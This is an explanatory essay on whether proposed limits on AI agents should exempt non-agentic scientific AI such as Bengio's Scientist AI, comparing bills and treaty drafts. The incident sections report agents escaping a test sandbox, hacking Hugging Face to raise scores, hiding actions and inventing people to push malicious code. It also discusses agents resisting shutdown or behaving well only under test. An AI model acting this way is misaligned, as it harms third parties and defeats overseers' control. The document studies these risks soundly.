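# Exempting non-agentic scientific AI from limits on autonomous AI agents

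## What is being limited and what would stay allowed

An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps with little human involvement. Several proposals would pause, cap or ban the most powerful agents while still allowing AI that helps science and medicine without acting on its own. The legal means of allowing it is an exemption, a clause that puts a defined class of systems outside the limit. The class usually suggested is non-agentic AI, which answers, predicts or explains but has no goals of its own and takes no actions beyond its output. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and is scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, has proposed the best-known system of this kind, which he calls Scientist AI.

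### Agents and question-answering systems

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a test that illustrates how an agent works. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers told each agent to obtain a protected piece of data inside a simulated computer network and left it to work out how. In a set-up like this, software around the model, known as scaffolding, shows the model the state of the machine, runs whatever command the model writes, and returns the result. The loop repeats, often many times, with no person approving the steps.

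Suppose a pharmacologist asks a model how likely a new compound is to damage the liver. The model returns "12 per cent" with some reasons and stops. She decides what to do next in the laboratory.

The same underlying model can do both jobs, which makes a legal test of agency hard to write. A system used through a chat window may also have goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out Scientist AI at length in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They class a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text as having no goals, but write that further training on human approval, which developers usually add, typically gives it goals.

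Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. Many researchers think this risk comes mainly from agents, and Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, went further and said that all the loss-of-control scenarios involve goal-seeking AI. Whatever a system's goal, it has a better chance of reaching it if it is still running and has more information and resources. A capable enough planner will therefore tend to adopt self-preservation and power as instrumental goals, meaning goals that help it achieve its main one, without anyone programming them in. Developers also struggle to specify the goals they want. They may write down a goal with a loophole in it, or state the goal well and still get a model that learned a different one that happened to look right during training. A system that computes a probability and has no goal that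 depends on what happens next gains nothing from staying switched on.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio links this to how companies train current models. The models first learn to imitate text by people with their own goals. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, then strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, including behaviour that merely pleases the human raters. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for what such training produces, not as a claim about consciousness.

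### The incidents of 2026

Until recently most of the evidence came from staged experiments. In May 2026 the evaluation group METR published a survey of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the survey documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, and in some of these the agents tried to hide what they had done.

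A worse incident occurred in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The test environment's only outside connection was a service for downloading approved packages. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach other OpenAI systems and then the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, broke in, and took information that raised their scores. METR later counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanging messages on an unauthorised board (*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

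In its test the same month, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safety filters, and a faulty prompt in some runs implied that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI does not think the prompt explains all the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

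In October, AISI followed up with *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which re-ran the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. In the accompanying post, AISI (2026) wrote that this behaviour is a concern outside the laboratory because people increasingly give models long tasks and leave them unsupervised. In simulations that AISI reported in September, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models.

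Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the word "rogue" for the OpenAI case, saying that the agent had a task and cheated at it. That seems right, and it fits well with Bengio's argument, which requires no malice, only a goal and a search for ways to reach it. The incidents fall well short of the catastrophic scenarios, though. They happened mostly under test conditions, and the agents in the two July cases were pursuing a score or a piece of data, with no sign of a wider bid for power. But the incidents do support the distinction that an exemption would rest on. A question-answering system with all of Mythos 5's hacking knowledge could have described the attack on the open-source project, but it could not have opened the accounts.

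### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio compares current AI training to training an actor, who learns to imitate or please people. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say. The design has several stages, and this account combines the 2025 paper with its update, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

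Scientist AI would differ from an ordinary language model first in how it treats its data. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", an ordinary model learns that people in interviews produce those words. Scientist AI would instead store the statement that the applicant *said* he agreed. That statement is true whatever he thinks, and the system would estimate separately whether he really agrees. The 2026 paper calls this step contextualisation. It is meant to let a user ask what is true and get an estimate of that, rather than a prediction of what a person would say.

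Next comes the world model, which generates theories, meaning causal explanations of the data. It weights each theory $T$ by how well it predicts the data $D$ and by how short it is:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\cdot 2^{-\text{length}(T)}$$

Length here is the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so every extra bit halves a theory's starting weight.

The inference machine then answers questions. It takes a question $X$ together with a candidate answer $Y$, and returns the probability that $Y$ is true, averaged over all the theories in proportion to their weights:

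$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose two theories of how the pharmacologist's compound works explain the existing data equally well, but the chance of liver damage is 60 per cent under one and zero under the other. If the machine gives the theories equal weight, it returns 30 per cent. A network trained in the usual way might settle on either theory and report its figure with full confidence. If it settled on the second, she would get no warning of possible liver damage.

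Nobody can add up every possible theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum, partly by training on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although playing well takes a large network. In the 2026 version, a final guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

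Two features are meant to keep the system from having goals. First, every question has one correct probability given the data and the starting weights, so the system can't choose an answer for its effects. Second, training never rewards the system for what happens after people use its answers, which rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that produces today's agents. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares the resulting system to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favouring any outcome.

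This system is still mostly a plan, which matters to anyone who wants to write it into law. The 2025 paper says that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on fairly small, specialised theories. The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, but it describes contextualisation only as a list of requirements, not as a finished algorithm. The proof also does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent.

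### The three pillars of agency

The 2025 paper breaks agency into three properties, each a matter of degree, building on earlier frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark.

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system, such as running code, using the internet or controlling equipment. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant and still have none.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system prefers some outcomes in the world and acts to bring them about. A chess program prefers winning to losing. An image classifier that simply fits its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer tells it to count errors on one category double.
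- **Intelligence** covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one of these would deal with most categories of loss-of-control risk. Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent but have no goals, and its affordances are limited to reporting probabilities. The design deliberately restricts both goals and affordances in case one of the measures fails.

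The claim is plausible but difficult to apply. Affordances are hard to eliminate because, as the same paper points out, even a system sealed inside a computer can affect the world through the people who read its output. A user could also supply a goal from outside by asking Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve it, having a script carry out the answer, feeding in the result and asking again. That loop is an agent, even though the model itself is unchanged. The claim also concerns only loss of control. A non-agentic system could still help someone design a bioweapon or tailored propaganda, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, and the paper calls for legislation and treaties in addition to technical guardrails.

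### Tool AI, narrow AI and training compute

Two broader categories often appear alongside Scientist AI. Narrow AI is built for one domain or task, such as predicting protein structures. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, uses "Tool AI" to mean AI that lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. An exemption would cover quite different systems depending on which of the three terms the drafter chose.

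| System | Non-agentic AI? | Tool AI? | Narrow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software that drives a car | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Highly capable general-purpose agent | No | No | No |

A self-driving car pursues a goal and acts in the world, but its knowledge and actions are limited to driving. Bengio and colleagues think people might safely operate such narrow agents, including ones that run drug-discovery equipment, if the agents' limits keep the risk small enough. An exemption only for non-agentic AI would exclude these agents, while an exemption only for narrow AI would exclude Scientist AI, which is meant to answer questions about anything.

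Legal thresholds usually rely on something easier to count, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of word-pieces in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-pieces comes to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Developers can calculate this before training starts, which makes it convenient for regulators, but regulators cannot tell from it whether the finished system is an agent. It also leaves out the computing a model uses while it runs, which AISI has found affects how hard a task agents can solve.

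Bengio and colleagues expect more compute to make agents more dangerous but Scientist AI safer, because it brings Scientist AI's answers closer to the correct probability. If they are right, a compute cap on exempt systems would limit the accuracy that the safety case depends on. But more accurate answers are also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

### The argument for an exemption

The political case comes from the 2025 paper's discussion of competition. Companies race for profit and states for military advantage, and each has reason to continue even if everyone may lose. Bengio and colleagues see global coordination as the only way out of this race. They hope that if the world can get many of AI's benefits safely, "it may be easier to coordinate on global regulations" against the worst risks. This is a prediction about how governments would behave, and they give no evidence for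 it at that point in the paper.

For the prediction to come true, non-agentic systems would have to deliver a good share of the benefits, including those driving the race, and stay non-agentic after the limit took effect. The benefits driving the race may be hard to deliver without agents. In his 2025 talk, Bengio himself attributed the commercial appeal of agents to replacing workers, which requires long-term planning and agency. A government that mainly wants new medicines might accept a limit that exempts non-agentic systems, but one that wants automated labour or an edge in cyber warfare would have much less reason to.

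Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that until recently the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio has since extended the design and now believes that the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics reply that the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter. If Bengio is right, the commercial objection is much weaker, but the exemption becomes harder to draft, because the system it was meant to protect would also be a component for building the agents that the limit was meant to stop.

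## How existing proposals write the limit and the exemption

A drafter can keep Scientist AI legal by defining the forbidden class to exclude non-agentic systems, or by defining it broadly and adding an exemption for some systems. Both forms can allow the same systems, but they may lead to different results in court because they put the burden of proof on different people. The US Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Morton Salt* (1948) that whoever claims a special exception to a statute's prohibition generally has to prove that it applies. A laboratory would therefore probably have to show that its system has no goals under a broad ban with an exemption, whereas the regulator would have to show that the system has goals under a ban on agents alone. It is hard to prove either claim about a large model, so the side with the burden of proof will often lose.

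Some existing proposals limit agents, some limit any system above a certain level of ability, and several base their limits on training compute. Three proposals in the US Congress rely mainly on a regulator that can hold back individual models.

### Exemptions by design, by domain and by size

An exemption by design depends on how a system works. For example, a clause for non-agentic AI would cover Scientist AI whether a user asked it about tumours or advertising. An exemption by domain depends on what a system is for. A clause for medicine would cover a surgical robot that plans and acts by itself, but not a general-purpose predictor, even if it is good at medicine. An exemption by size covers any system below a threshold, usually of training compute, whether it is an agent or a predictor.

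Several drafters have combined these approaches. The choice matters most for a large, general, non-agentic system, because neither a medical clause nor a compute threshold will exempt it. Scientist AI will be such a system if LawZero manages to build it at full scale.

### Limits on agents

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, published in *Science* in 2024, proposes the most direct limit on agents. It recommends forbidding developers to build "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon.

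Some proposals call for a ban rather than safety testing because of the instrumental goals that Bengio and others worry about, such as avoiding shutdown. An agent that plans far ahead has reason to behave well during a test if misbehaviour would get it switched off, so passing the test is weak evidence that the agent is safe. A test realistic enough to bring out the misbehaviour might itself be dangerous.

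This proposal needs no exemption for science. A predictor that returns a probability falls outside the ban because it doesn't rank plans by how well they serve a goal, and the burden of arguing otherwise would fall on the regulator. The ban still covers long-term planning agents used for science, even for a good cause, such as a system that plans and runs a five-year programme of cancer experiments.

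The terms "designed" and "sufficiently capable" would be hard to apply in practice. A company that trains a language model on week-long programming tasks could say that it designed the model to write code and that the planning emerged by itself. Cohen and colleagues leave governments to define "sufficiently capable". They suggest estimating what resources it would take to build an agent with specified dangerous capabilities, and basing regulation on that estimate. So even the proposal most clearly about agency would probably include a compute threshold.

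In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, so that the developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. His category of Tool AI gets a safe harbour, where the usual rule would apply and an injured person would have to show fault. The safe harbour works as an exemption by design for Scientist AI, which lacks autonomy, and more like an exemption by domain for a protein-structure predictor, which also lacks generality.

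Aguirre adds two hard caps, however. Nobody could train a system on more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or run one at more than 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second. For a sense of scale, Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the models of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The operating cap therefore allows about 100,000 of them to work as a single system, and a machine running flat out at that rate would take nearly four months to reach the training cap:

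$$\frac{10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{20}\ \text{FLOP per second}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

The operating cap is a sensible addition because it covers what a training threshold misses. But both caps are based only on the number of operations, so they restrict Scientist AI as tightly as an agent. If Bengio and colleagues are right that extra compute improves Scientist AI, Aguirre's caps would eventually stop that improvement, even though his liability rules favour this kind of system.

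That point may be close. The training cap is about fifty times the compute that the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Epoch AI has also found that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase would take less than three years.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, defines the AI it would ban by its level of ability. Most people in the field describe superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy a system that meets either of two definitions. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, one covers any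 system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The other covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The summary that the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had published three weeks earlier as *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* was broader. Under one of its two definitions, a system only had to *match* human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or be easy to modify to do so. The other covered systems able to disempower humanity by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The difference between matching people in a broad range of tasks and beating them in most matters for drafting, because under the earlier wording a prosecutor could make a fair case against models that companies were already selling.

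Neither version of the performance test depends on agency. If Scientist AI worked as Bengio hopes, it would answer most questions better than people can, so it would meet the definition and be banned. It fares better on the destruction test, because a system that only reports probabilities can't carry anything out, but failing one test is enough for the ban to apply. The "easily modified" wording is an even bigger problem for a predictor, since a short script can turn one into an agent.

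The bill also lists traits that may come before superintelligence. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar describes them as the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. He presented these as grounds for a ban. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for the regulator to watch. The ban also covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands, according to the 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

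The ban covers deceiving people and resisting shutdown, which are things agents do, but it also covers weapons uplift, which can come from knowledge alone. It could therefore apply to a non-agentic model that researchers built to design vaccines. An exemption based on a model's design would conflict with the weapons clause in that case. The weapons clause should probably take precedence, because the case for exempting non-agentic AI is based on loss of control, not misuse.

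For AI below superintelligence, the bill would impose a pause covering every system trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The pause would start at once and last, with no fixed end date, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells such systems would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call reports. Breaking the rules could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and the sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty" in their summary.

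Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about the prospect of "medical breakthroughs". But the sponsors' summary, their press release and press accounts of the bill mention no exemption for scientific or medical systems. Summaries can omit details, so only the statutory text can confirm that there is none. As described, the bill spares medical AI only if it falls below the compute threshold. A cancer-research model trained on 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be stopped just as a chatbot of that size would, and its developer would have to apply for the same charter.

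### Definitions by outcome and the presumption that repairs them

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* describes a more general weakness of the destruction test. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a looser term for AI with roughly human-level ability across all domains. If a ban covers whatever could lead to human extinction, a regulator can prove a breach conclusively only after the disaster. Product-safety law and export controls avoid this problem by attaching liability to a risky earlier state, whatever the maker intended. The lawyer expects that a vaguely worded ban would resemble the EU's AI Act, with civil fines after the event and companies that learn to satisfy the letter of the rules. The lawyer would instead copy nuclear treaties, because they banned concrete precursors.

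The criticism seems right about the destruction test alone. It is less damaging to the Sanders and Casar bill as a whole, because the bill also has a compute threshold and a list of precursor traits, and a regulator could use these first.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft also defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". But if a developer breaks the treaty's limits without explicit authorisation from the treaty's agency, everyone must assume that the developer was trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector doesn't have to show what a model could do or what anyone intended.

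This is severe for a scientific laboratory, because neither a good purpose nor a safe design is a defence. The laboratory would need permission in advance, so the exemption would cover only what the agency chose to authorise. The draft's definition of AI is also broad. It includes systems that learn from experience and improve, which describes a good deal of ordinary scientific software, most of which is legal only because it is small.

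### Limits on training compute

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of training, measured in compute. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and requires monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Both thresholds are low; Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twenty times the upper one.

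MIRI describes the agreement as "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". The word "current" matters to a drafter because people could keep using many existing systems, but new scientific systems could exceed the limit. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3, a model that proposes protein sequences and structures, on 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its researchers used the ESM3 family to design a new fluorescent protein. ESM3 is narrow and has no goals or tools of its own, yet its largest version would be seven per cent over MIRI's limit. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, needed only a few times 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and would have fallen below even the monitoring threshold.

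The draft agreement could allow a successor to ESM3. Its executive council can authorise exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and these can include supervised runs above the ban threshold. This adds an exemption by domain to the existing one by size. Approval would also depend on diplomacy, since a little over a third of the council could block any exception for reasons unrelated to safety. The domain exemption fits Scientist AI badly because a system meant to answer questions about anything belongs to no single field. The council would have to approve it as something close to a general-purpose model, which the agreement exists to prevent.

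The campaign group PauseAI wants to pause the most powerful general-purpose systems, and it states that narrow AI for diagnosing disease is not a target. Exempting that domain would protect narrow tools such as tumour detectors, but it would give less protection to a hospital whose diagnostic assistant is a general-purpose language model with medical software around it. The hospital could probably keep using its assistant, but the underlying model would stop improving because the pause would still apply to it.

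The same model can be banned under one proposal and allowed under another. The earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion word-pieces, takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. That is six times the threshold for MIRI's ban, but less than one per cent of what Aguirre allows. It is also 60 per cent of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, so its developer could carry on. These figures stay the same if the developer then adds scaffolding, internet access and a goal. Under the Sanders and Casar pause, a compute threshold on its own would therefore let a company turn this model into an agent, but would stop work on a non-agentic predictor that takes twice as much compute to train.

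### Bills that leave the decision to a regulator

Under the proposals with the most institutional detail, what a developer may do depends more on what evaluators find than on how the statute defines a class of AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were under consideration in Congress on 4 December 2026, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it establish evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models.

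The oldest of these proposals began as a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two representatives and four cosponsors introduced its frontier-oversight core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts this sequence.

The June draft required developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before to publish a framework for handling frontier risks, among other duties, ArcaMax reported. A revenue threshold exempts most university groups and research charities without mentioning science. It would also exempt a start-up with little revenue and a very capable agent, so it is a poor substitute for an exemption based on danger. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive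 of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. Independent verification organisations would test the models, as under FRONTIER.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, including internally. Models would have to meet government-set standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also make companies set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities"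 or on what they put into developing frontier models, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers are enough to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

The comparison mentions no exemption for scientific or medical systems in any of the three proposals. It is a short news analysis and could easily have left out a minor clause, so a drafter should check the definitions in each text. These proposals need an exemption less than a ban does, because an evaluator who tests for loss of control should find less to worry about in a system with no goals and no tools, and can clear it for that reason.

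Two parts of the SAFE AI Act come close to regulating agency without using the word. The oversight power concerns how much an AI system does without people, and a liability rule makes developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that sells autonomous agents would bear the full risk of this liability, but a model that only answers questions would take few such actions. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to prefer non-agentic designs, without requiring the government to certify anything as non-agentic in advance. The growth limits weaken this incentive, because CAISI could apply them to a frontier model however harmless its design.

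### The provisions compared

Of these nine proposals, only Cohen and colleagues' clearly exempts non-agentic AI by design, through its definition of what is forbidden. Aguirre's proposal makes such an exemption for liability but not for its compute caps. The others mostly protect science indirectly, by exempting small systems or medical uses, or by letting officials decide.

This is understandable, because compute is easy to count and everyone knows roughly what a medical device is, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. But it means that several of the proposals would allow a small or medical agent and block Scientist AI. In the table, "none described" means that the sponsors' summaries or published accounts mention no exemption for science or medicine.

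| Proposal | What it restricts | Threshold | Who decides | What stays free | Kind of exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Building long-term planning agents | "Sufficiently capable", for governments to define | National regulators | Non-agentic AI and weaker agents | By design, through the definition |
| Aguirre | Very large systems; strict liability for autonomous, general, intelligent ones | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in training, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second in operation | Governments for the caps, courts for liability | Tool AI below the caps | By design or domain for liability; by size for the caps |
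| MIRI draft agreement | Large training runs and dangerous AI research | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> | Executive council, by two-thirds vote | Current safe applications, small runs, approved fields | By size and by domain |
| If Anyone Builds It treaty draft | Superintelligence and the steps towards it | The treaty's own limits, with a presumption against anyone who breaks them | The treaty's agency | Work within the limits or with authorisation | By size and by permission |
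| PauseAI | The most powerful general-purpose systems | Power and generality | An international agency | Narrow AI, such as diagnostic tools | By domain |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI until rules exist | Human-level performance tests; 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the pause | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Systems below 10<sup>25</sup> that meet no banned definition; chartered systems later | By size; none described for science or medicine |
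| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous frontier models | $500 million in revenue in the June draft | Commerce Department regulator, with independent verifiers | Developers outside its scope | By company size in the June draft; none described for science or medicine |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Advanced models | Commerce Department regulator, with independent verifiers | Approved models | None described |
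| SAFE AI Act | Deployment of models that fail federal standards; growth in capabilities if CAISI sets limits | Frontier models | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Models that pass | None described |

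## Weighing the benefits a pause would delay

Most of these proposals would slow some AI that might have helped doctors treat patients sooner, and people would die in the meantime. This is the opportunity-cost objection to a pause. An exemption for non-agentic AI addresses this objection only to the extent that the exempt systems can deliver the same treatments.

### The medicine at stake

The most ambitious account of these benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. His predictions include treatments for nearly all infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He says these are guesses.

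Amodei reasons that a handful of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Talented people often make them years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks much more intelligence could speed up such discoveries tenfold. He doubts a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and build on one another.

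About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent a twelfth of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in about 50 million additional deaths.

Amodei's forecast of the benefits of powerful AI describes agents that work on their own for days or weeks, order materials and run laboratory robots. He calls such an AI a "virtual biologist" and says the most common misreading of his argument is to picture a tool for analysing data. An exemption for non-agentic systems therefore may not preserve all the benefits he forecasts.

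Some of his argument does carry over. If hundreds of discoveries are waiting for someone to connect facts biologists already know, a system that only answers questions could suggest the connections and leave the experiments to people. Aguirre went further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), arguing that AI tools can create the beneficial technologies without AGI.

### A break-even formula

A simple inequality puts the lives lost to delay and the lives saved from catastrophe on the same scale. On lives alone, a pause pays if

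$$\Delta p \times N > (1-s)\times b\times T$$

Here $\Delta p$ is how much the pause reduces the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and $N$ is the number of people at stake. $b$ is the number of lives that AI would save per year without a pause, $T$ is the length of the pause in years, and $s$ is the share of those benefits that the exemption keeps.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has 8 billion people, the delayed benefits would save 5 million lives a year and the pause lasts ten years. With no exemption, $s$ is zero and the pause results in 50 million more deaths. Dividing by 8 billion gives a break-even cut in risk of 0.625 percentage points. If the exemption keeps 60 per cent of the benefits, the additional deaths fall to 20 million and the break-even cut to 0.25 points.

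An exemption that keeps little of the benefit barely changes the result. At $s = 0.1$, the pause still leads to 45 million deaths, and the break-even cut is 0.56 points. The last column below shows an extreme case in which AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths a year from the first day.

| Share of benefits kept ($s$) | Lives lost over ten years if $b$ is 5 million | Break-even cut in risk | Break-even cut if $b$ is 62 million |
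|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 0.625 points | 7.8 points |
| 0.1 | 45 million | 0.56 points | 7.0 points |
| 0.3 | 35 million | 0.44 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.6 | 20 million | 0.25 points | 3.1 points |

With the modest value of $b$, the exemption rarely decides whether to pause. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk by five points should favour it with or without an exemption, and someone who thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth of a point should oppose it either way. A 60 per cent exemption changes the answer only for people whose estimate falls between 0.25 and 0.625 points, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. The exemption would still save 30 million lives, which is reason enough to want it. In the extreme case the range is 3.1 to 7.8 points, and many people's estimates fall within it. So the more someone believes Amodei about medicine, the more the exemption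 matters to whether they should accept a pause.

### Future people and people now alive

The formula counts only people alive today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counted future people. He estimated that we lose more than ten trillion potential lives for each second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies, even counting only ordinary biological humans.

Bostrom saw this as a reason for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Anyone who accepts this view would give the medical objection little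 weight, whether or not scientific AI is exempted.

Many people don't accept that extinction is bad partly because it prevents future people from existing, and governments don't act on that view. The alternative is a person-affecting view, which counts the harm to the people extinction kills but not the loss of future people. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. He worked out that balance in detail in 2026.

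Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy whenever the probability $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

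$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which means any risk below about 97 per cent. The 1,400 years do most of the work here. If success brought only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The choice between now and never is also a poor model of a pause, and the paper goes on to ask how long to wait if safety improves with time. If the starting risk is $p_0$, safety work reduces it at a continuous rate $r$, and the yearly death rate is $m_0$ before superintelligence and $m_1$ after it, the best waiting time is

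$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}$$

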